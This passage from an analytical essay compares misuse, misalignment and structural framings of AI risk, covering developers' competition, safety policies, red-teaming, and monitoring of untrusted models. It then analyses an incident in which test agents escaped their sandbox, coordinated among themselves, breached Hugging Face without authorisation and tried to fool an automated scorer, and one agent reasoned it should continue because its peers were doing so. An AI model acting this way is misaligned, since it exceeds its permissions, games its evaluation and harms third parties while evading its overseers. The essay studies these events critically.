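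That claim could be true, but a pause would make the world less safe only if Anthropic's presence in the race reduces the danger from its rivals by more than its own models add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rivals alone pose a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's research and example would cut this to 8 per cent. If Anthropic's own models add an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total is about 8.9 per cent and the company should stay in the race. If they add 3 per cent, the total is about 10.8 per cent and it should leave. The policy contains no such estimate. Every developer is also tempted to think it is more careful than average, which cannot be true of all of them.

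Anthropic did adopt some safeguards against fooling itself. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other companies pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. It also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. This is more honest than treating a small share of a large risk as a small risk. But the company still judges its own case, since the policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

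Anthropic's history also suggests that one company can influence the others. The company says it introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. They might have done so anyway, but a developer that cites this influence as a reason to stay in the race can't also say that nothing it does alone matters.

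### Asking for limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

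Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's response that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". On Nefsky's account, each signature could help even though none was decisive. The signatories were trying to change the rules, as Young thought participants should. But signing did not oblige any company to do anything while the rules stayed the same.

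The statement is also weak evidence about what kind of problem the companies face. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two developers that both rush. But some companies might prefer to take care if they could be sure the others would too, which economists call an assurance game. Solving a prisoner's dilemma usually takes a penalty for rushing, whereas in an assurance game it may be enough for the companies to be able to check on each other. Public support for pacing is only a weak sign of an assurance game, because a company that intended to rush would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

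Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such checks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could verify its safety practices. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what others did. His other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depended on others' cooperation.

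Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is some evidence that one company's decision can change another's. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, rivals still have only part of the assurance they need.

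The claim that a company cannot act alone also has a legal basis when it concerns common limits, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's suggestion that governments might have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

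Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from rules that keep everyone in their current position. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, similarly complained that Amodei's later proposals would impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but makers of small models cannot.

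Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. He quotes a Politico report that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A developer does not fulfil a duty to help change the rules by asking only for rules that suit it, although a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. These criticisms give legislators a reason to seek advice from others too.

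### What the companies did on their own

According to Axios, Altman said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training. This shows that a company can stop in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence that a company will hold back before something goes wrong, because OpenAI had an urgent problem to fix.

Anthropic's delay in the autumn is a better test. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to strengthen security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had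 released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports.

The delay probably cost Anthropic something, but it caused no obvious backlash from investors. The company's shares, which had fallen below their initial price the week before, rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that investors approved, but it suggests that they don't immediately punish every delay.

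Not all competitors waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. If true, this supports Anthropic's prediction that others would go ahead. But it does not show that the delay made the world less safe, since Google might have released the models on the same dates without it. Six weeks is also too short to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

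Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors ever faster. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's proposed rule.

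Competition may explain why Anthropic waits two weeks when it thinks everyone should wait two or three months. Another possible reason is that Amodei considers the short wait an experiment, which he says may get longer. If competition is the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to lengthen its wait as soon as its rivals adopt one.

By early December the rules had changed very little. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. But the United States had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. New AI rules may have a better chance in Congress in January, when the Democrats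 take control, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Until then, developers have to decide what to do under the existing rules.

### When is competition a justification?

Competition explains a developer's conduct if the developer would have acted differently without it. This helps a regulator decide what to change, but it doesn't show that the conduct was right, just as the hope of making money explains most frauds without excusing them.

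To justify its conduct, the developer has to show that holding back would have done too little good, or too much harm, to be worth it. Harm to the public matters most here, because a smaller market share counts for little against a risk to strangers' lives. The developer also has to justify each skipped precaution separately. Even if competition makes it impractical for any company to stop for a year, that does not justify skipping a test that takes a week, just as competition from Airbus did not justify Boeing's reliance on one sensor. The justification is weaker for a company that adds to the competitive pressure, and Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

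A developer that is justified in continuing still has obligations. It should take what precautions it can and tell the public how dangerous its models are in total, not only how much they add to the danger from other developers' models. It should also support rules that would bind both it and its rivals, even if it would lose its lead as a result. And it should pay for the harm that its carelessness causes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts this last point, arguing that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed a new AI law.

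A developer that cites competition to justify its decisions should be ready to say what it would do without competition. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns competition. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, competition is not what keeps Anthropic from pausing, and the company has to defend its decision by showing that the benefits are worth the risk and that it can build such systems safely.

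## How does each framing shape research priorities?

A developer that cannot end a race by itself still chooses its own research, and that choice depends partly on how it classifies the danger. Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent can pay for one project. If it worries about the dismissed administrator, it might study how to recognise a suspicious order. If it worries that the agent confuses databases, it might test the agent on record systems it has never seen. If it worries that every hospital in the region has dropped its checks, it might pay an economist to study how to restore them, or decide that the problem is someone else's responsibility.

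Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people worried about misuse looked for lessons in fields such as biotechnology, where discoveries can have both peaceful and harmful uses, while people worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to involve social scientists and historians, because many study how wars, segregation and other bad outcomes can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them. Social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with some exceptions, mainly in economics.

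The table extends this comparison to research priorities. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and unfamiliar conditions, and interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

| | Misuse | Accident and misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could a hostile user do with this model? | Will the system do what its developer intends, even in new situations? | What pushes careful people to take this risk? |
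| Experts | Specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and crime | Machine learning researchers and safety engineers | Economists, political scientists, historians and lawyers |
| Typical work | Threat models, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, restricted access | Robustness, oversight, interpretability | Institutions, coordination, studies of incentives |
| Sign of success | Skilled testers cannot get dangerous help | The system behaves well in unfamiliar tests, and overseers notice when it does not | The risk falls across the industry and stays low when one company cheats |

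Researchers can learn within weeks whether testers broke a safeguard, but they may wait years to learn whether an agreement between companies held. They also can't rerun those years without the agreement to see what difference it made. A young researcher who needs results therefore has a reason to work on safeguards, whichever danger they think is biggest.

Some research fits more than one framing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a research agenda on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, covers both tests with several agents and who is liable for harm the agents cause together.

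### From threat model to safety case

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan shows in detail how a framing becomes a research programme. Shah and colleagues address misuse in roughly this order:

1. Researchers write a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of attacker could use an AI model to do severe harm.
2. They set a threshold, the level of capability at which the model would help that attacker significantly more than existing tools do.
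3. They test whether the model is near the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, monitor requests, restrict some capabilities to approved users, and protect the model from theft.
5. A "red team" of testers plays the attacker and tries to defeat the safeguards.
6. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use.

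The tests use substitutes for the real harm, since it would be unethical to let an amateur try to build a biological weapon. Testers can set multiple-choice questions, give an agent a practical task, ask an expert to grade long answers, or measure how much the model helps people with a difficult task. They also have to bring out the model's full capabilities, as a determined attacker would. On one set of hacking tasks, researchers raised performance by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving a model tools and letting it reason in steps.

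A developer can make two kinds of safety case. If the model does badly in capability tests, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm and needs no special safeguards. This argument holds even if somebody steals the model, but fails if somebody later finds a much better way to use it. If the model does well, the developer has to argue that the safeguards have withstood testing.

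The second argument is harder to make. If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about 30 of 10,000 similar attempts by outsiders would succeed. Real attackers may also be more patient than the testers. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They say red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledge that connecting this to the overall risk needs more research.

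An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends starting from a harm and looking at everything that contributes to it, rather than starting from a model's capabilities and working out how they might lead to harm. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the emphasis on broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The criticism is partly unfair to Google DeepMind, whose sequence begins with an attacker and a harm. But most of its countermeasures are ones a developer applies to its own product. The main exception is a proposal to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure.

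### Two lines of defence against misalignment

The plan for misalignment begins with training. Developers usually train a model by rewarding good outputs, but this becomes difficult when the model's knowledge exceeds that of the people judging it. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to help the judges. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers, helping a person notice subtle errors they would otherwise have missed. Developers would then train the model on a wide range of situations, especially those in which it fails.

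The second line of defence assumes that this training may not have worked. The developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one. To test the arrangement, a red team instructs or retrains the model to attempt harm and sees whether the monitors catch it. The monitors may also be AI systems, however, and could themselves be misaligned.

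Both plans include monitoring and limits on access, so a developer that uses them against hostile users also gets some protection against a misaligned model. Other work may reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, an agent that carries out every order will also carry out the dismissed administrator's orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques could make misuse easier because they give people finer control over what a system does.

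Alignment may be worth the extra misuse, and the paper does not conclude that developers should give it up. It proposes research into ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control. It also proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of misuse risks, which would take little effort and make alignment researchers consider misuse.

### Are mistakes and structural risks somebody else's job?

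Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them. They argue that testing and similar precautions have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. Developers can also make systems more capable, release them in stages, keep them out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, and have a separate program check actions before they take effect.

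The plan covers only "severe" harm, meaning harm significant to humanity as a whole. A fatal self-driving car crash, like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, would fall outside it however common such deaths became. This is a reasonable way to rank catastrophes, but it offers little guidance on how much attention ordinary accidents deserve.

Shah and colleagues' reason for setting mistakes aside also depends on people continuing to take the precautions. In the hospital example, confirming each bulk deletion was ordinary safety engineering, and the hospitals stopped doing it because of competition. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces competing with rivals could take similar risks. Their reason for setting mistakes aside is therefore weakest where structural risk, which they also set aside, is greatest.

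More capable systems may not make fewer mistakes in total, because people will give them more to do. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year and makes one serious mistake in every 10,000, or 100 a year. If a better version makes half as many mistakes per action but takes three million actions a year, the total rises to 150.

They leave out structural risks for different reasons. These risks vary so much that each may need its own approach, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. Addressing many of them would also require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. Shah and colleagues add that their technical work would still help, since a regulator can more easily require AI systems to meet a standard if developers know how to train systems to meet it.

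This is a fair division of labour for a paper about technical methods, and Shah and colleagues say plainly that governance is at least as important. But their plan against misuse depends on what other companies do. Suppose three developers offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of defeating the safeguards at two of them and a 60 per cent chance at the third. The attacker will choose the third, so even perfect safeguards at the other two would barely lower the chance of a successful attack. Shah and colleagues make the same point without the numbers.

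Structural risks are supposed to build up slowly, yet Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development and leave very little calendar time to deal with new problems. Legislatures would not work any faster, so they might have two years to respond to a risk when they would once have had ten.

A developer can also study structural risks that it can't solve. It knows things that outsiders would struggle to find out, such as whether a rival's launch has ever led it to shorten a safety test. If several developers gave this information to an independent researcher, the researcher could estimate how much competition affects safety work.

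### What triggers a company's safety policy?

Leading developers have turned some of these priorities into rules. A frontier safety policy lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the company should do when a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also addresses models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for models that greatly speed up AI research.

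None of these thresholds directly concerns structural risk. The thresholds for automated research come closest, because a model that speeds up research could also speed up the race between developers. But they measure what one company's model can do, and would not detect an industry-wide cutback in safety testing. Where the policies take competition into account, it can be a reason to do less. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait if a careless rival is close behind.

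*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry. Developers' policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for racial or other discrimination. But the chip maker NVIDIA's policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and the AI developer Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use without malice. So companies can write thresholds for harms other than catastrophes.

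A structural threshold would have to measure several companies at once. For example, developers could agree to call in a regulator if the average time they spent testing a new model fell below four weeks. A regulator or an industry body could operate such a threshold, but no company could do so alone because it would need its rivals' figures. That may explain the gap in company policies better than indifference does.

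Large companies rarely mention structural risk in public either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They also surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, who put two structural dangers, competition at the expense of safety and the concentration of power, among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either danger, while 35 acknowledged the danger of weapons and cyberattacks.

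Companies acknowledged misalignment only slightly more often. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two misalignment. These figures measure public statements, which may differ from what a company does. Lawyers would probably advise a company against saying publicly that competition was making it careless. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew it in December 2025.

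### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that show how differently a developer can respond to misuse and misalignment. At the start of the month, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The danger depended on who was using the model, so OpenAI could reduce it by choosing who could use those abilities. Other customers could still use Astra without them.

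Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Choosing trustworthy customers would not solve that problem, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can do harm even when its user is honest. OpenAI therefore withheld the model from the whole public.

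A company may still be able to sell most of its product if it treats a danger as misuse, but may have nothing to sell if it treats the danger as misalignment. When a test result is ambiguous, the company therefore has a commercial incentive to interpret it as misuse. That is a good reason to let outside evaluators see the result too. Neither decision limited what OpenAI's rivals could release.

### Who should hold the weights?

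Limiting access can reduce misuse, but it can also give more power to whoever controls access. This conflict is greatest over a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want developers to guard the weights of dangerous models closely, even from most of their own staff. People who obtain the weights can often remove the model's refusals with a little extra training, and the developer can't take the weights back. But a company that keeps the weights also decides who may use the model, at what price and for what purposes, and it can remove the refusals for itself or a favoured customer. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, this control becomes the concentration of power feared by the experts Saeri and colleagues consulted.

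AI safety and AI ethics researchers tend to work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, collected up to July 2025. Safety researchers studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mainly as a misuse problem, while ethics researchers were more likely to discuss them in connection with liability and accountability. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a subset. About 95 per cent of the papers did little of either.

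The table compares four ways to handle the weights of a model that could help attackers.

| Choice | Effect on misuse | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| One company keeps them | The company can monitor users and ban them | The company decides alone who gets what |
| Several approved companies hold copies | Thieves and attackers can target the least careful company | Customers refused by one company can try another |
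| The developer publishes them after a delay | Defenders have time to prepare | The developer's advantage is temporary |
| The developer publishes them at once | Nobody can monitor users or withdraw the model | Anyone with enough computing power can run and study it |

The best choice depends on how well people can defend themselves. If a model's main danger is that it finds flaws in software, delaying the release of its weights is attractive because defenders can use the model to find and repair those flaws first. A delay does less against a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update. The case for keeping that model's weights private is strong, but the company that keeps them should then accept outside checks on its leaders.

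Publishing a model's weights spreads control less than it may appear to, because the largest models need expensive computers. A small charity that downloads such a model may still have to rent computers from a big technology company, but it can change the model and switch suppliers.

Measuring misuse risk against existing tools can hide a further structural problem. Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on how much a model would help an attacker compared with those tools. Suppose each newly published model is 10 per cent more helpful to attackers than the one before, and developers consider only increases of at least 25 per cent significant. No release would cross the threshold, but after ten releases attackers would have tools about 2.6 times as helpful as at the start. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year would solve this. It would also make it harder for a developer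 to argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's is already available.

### What researchers publish

Counts of papers give a rough picture of where research effort goes. Silva collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted them by title and abstract, and a second model and a human reviewer checked samples. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Silva sorted the 2,182 safety papers by topic, so the table regroups them by framing.

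| Framing | Silva's topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous capabilities, biological risk | 558 | 25.6% |
| Accident and misalignment | Interpretability, alignment training, oversight, monitoring, deception, control and related theory | 1,346 | 61.7% |
| Structural risk | Systems of several agents, policy, strategy and forecasting | 46 | 2.1% |
| Unclear | Resistance to adversarial inputs, harm evaluations, auditing, AI welfare | 232 | 10.6% |

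The boundary between misuse and misalignment is uncertain. The 398 papers on alignment training are counted under misalignment, but alignment training includes teaching models to refuse harmful requests, which is a defence against misuse. If all 398 were moved, misuse would have 956 papers and misalignment 948. Structural risk would still have about 2 per cent of the total.

That figure understates the work on structural risk, though. Silva defined safety research as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, which excludes much research on institutions. Silva put another 140 papers on regulation and standards under ethics, and did not search economics or political science journals. The count is good evidence that structural risk is a minor topic at computer science conferences, but weak evidence about research as a whole.

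The definition of safety also affects the total. *Brainrot* (2026), which examined work on generative AI at leading conferences, found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, or about 12 per cent of the papers there. Silva found 1,282 for the same year, using a narrower definition and a different set of conferences. Neither count measures money or staff, and a single trial of whether a model helps people with laboratory work could cost more than dozens of interpretability papers.

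An older count shows that companies and universities had different research interests. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', dealt with areas where people were already using the products, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues attributed 53 papers on misinformation to the universities and eight to the companies.

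### Do framings set priorities or follow them?

These patterns could mean that framings direct research, or that researchers adopt the framings that suit what they can already do. Google DeepMind's plan partly supports the second explanation. In it, Shah and colleagues based their categories on countermeasures and mainly chose methods that fit how developers already build models. The plan was therefore likely to leave out any category for which a developer had no countermeasure.

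Silva's figures support the same conclusion. Silva found 28 papers on biological risk, deception, the control of misaligned systems and tests for dangerous capabilities combined, compared with 761 on interpretability. We would expect many more papers on those four topics if fear of catastrophe determined what researchers did. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated scores, and about 1 per cent included studies of people. Researchers seem to prefer questions that they can answer with a model and a computer. But Silva's count may leave out some work on catastrophic risks, since companies often publish tests for dangerous capabilities in reports on their own models, and researchers may keep details about biological weapons secret.

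Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm done by their products, and that a philosophy concerned with human extinction has drawn attention to the model itself and away from its everyday use. They also point out that the companies withhold most of the data that outsiders would need to study that use. Their counts can't separate these causes, because a company that sincerely feared extinction might publish much the same papers as one that wanted to avoid embarrassing findings.

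The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes how framing and ability can reinforce each other. It cites research showing that companies tend to interpret new duties to fit their existing routines and staff. A company full of machine learning engineers will probably treat a new risk as a machine learning problem, hire more engineers to work on it, and become even more likely to see the next risk that way.

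Framings can still have effects of their own. Once a company writes a threshold into its policy, it needs staff, time and money to design a test for it. Two changes in 2025 could help measure this effect. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. If thresholds direct research, work on manipulation should have grown at Google DeepMind relative to OpenAI after these changes. The comparison would be imperfect, because Google DeepMind may have added the threshold only once its researchers knew how to test for it.

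## Would another classification handle a real case better?

Developers use these categories mainly to plan for harm, while investigators, courts and regulators have to classify it afterwards, when they know more of the facts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers without any person telling them to. The attack is a good case for comparing classifications because two detailed reports describe it and it fits none of the usual categories neatly.

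### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with the longer technical report it summarises. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a contractor had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

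OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string of characters. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it gives customers' models to see what the models could do without them.

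On 8 July some agents found a place where they could leave messages for each other, and a way onto the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its systems and copied some private data and code. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

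Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the flaws. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each string. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI program sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, though METR had no time to check these results carefully. OpenAI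 puts more weight on the search for solutions, but most of the agents seem to have had both aims. OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents expected, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR's evidence suggests that the AI knew it was hacking, although Fortune (2026) wrote in July, before either investigation was complete, that it "didn't know". Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. This evidence is limited because the records were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI to read them, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

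Several decisions at OpenAI came before the attack:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alarm led staff to the hacking test. They traced the activity to agents that were using shared software as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July:** after that software crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about.
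- **7 July:** the hacking tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the response did not know what the message board meant.

OpenAI also had software that looks for signs of trouble in agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This part of the story depends on OpenAI's own account, since METR did not examine the company's safeguards or response.

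Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches, and all three companies blamed misconfigured tests at least in part. Such cases may look alike from outside but differ in what the agent could have known. If an agent is mistakenly connected to the real internet and told that everything it can reach is a practice target, it may have no way of knowing that it is attacking a real company.

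The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a useful contrast because people directed it. Anthropic said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers chose the targets and gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of important decisions.

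### Misuse, accident or misalignment?

The label on the Hugging Face attack changed within days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. It had already told law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The programmer Simon Willison now files the case on his blog under "accidental-cyberattacks", a tag he uses for several related posts (Willison, 2026). The damage to Hugging Face was the same under either description, but people had learned who had been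 running the agents and why.

No person used the agents to harm Hugging Face, so the attack was not misuse. It was an accident in the broad sense if only people's intentions count, but not in the narrow sense, because OpenAI had seen similar behaviour beforehand. The espionage campaign was plainly misuse.

With only these two labels, the Hugging Face attack gets the same label as cases like the hospital agent that confuses two databases. But the hospital agent has no sign that it is doing anything wrong, while many of OpenAI's agents had written that the attack was outside their task. Under Google DeepMind's four areas, the hospital agent's error is a mistake and the attack is misalignment, because OpenAI's agents knowingly acted against their developer's intent.

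The attack fails the one-actor test for structural risk, because OpenAI could have prevented it. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so retraining that model would have changed them all. OpenAI could also have kept the test switched off after 5 July. The case for calling the attack structural is that it arose from the interaction of hundreds of agents, and no agent could have carried it out alone as quickly. Some agents refused and the attack went ahead anyway, so changing one agent would probably not have prevented it. But this makes the attack structural only if each agent counts as a separate system.

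The four areas described the agents' behaviour well but provide little information about the company's conduct, because "misalignment" would be the right label whether OpenAI had ignored five warnings or received none.

### The organisation around the agents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks by their proximate cause, and its scheme covers a company's own conduct. The cause is intentional in malicious use, structural in AI races, accidental in organisational risks and internal in rogue AIs, where the danger comes from the AI itself. The espionage campaign counts as malicious use under this scheme.

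The attack on Hugging Face fits two of the four categories. Hendrycks and colleagues count "proxy gaming" among the ways an AI can go rogue. An AI does this when it pursues a measure of success at the expense of the real goal, as the agents did when they tried to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's organisation also failed. The attack would not have happened if the agents had kept to their tasks, or if OpenAI had stopped the tests and kept them stopped, since the agents would then not have been running in July, so it would be arbitrary to call only one of these failures the cause.

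*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers a way around this problem. Its main kinds of risk are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and it puts race dynamics, accidents and indifference in a separate group. One could therefore classify the attack as misalignment and also ask whether indifference or haste at OpenAI had contributed.

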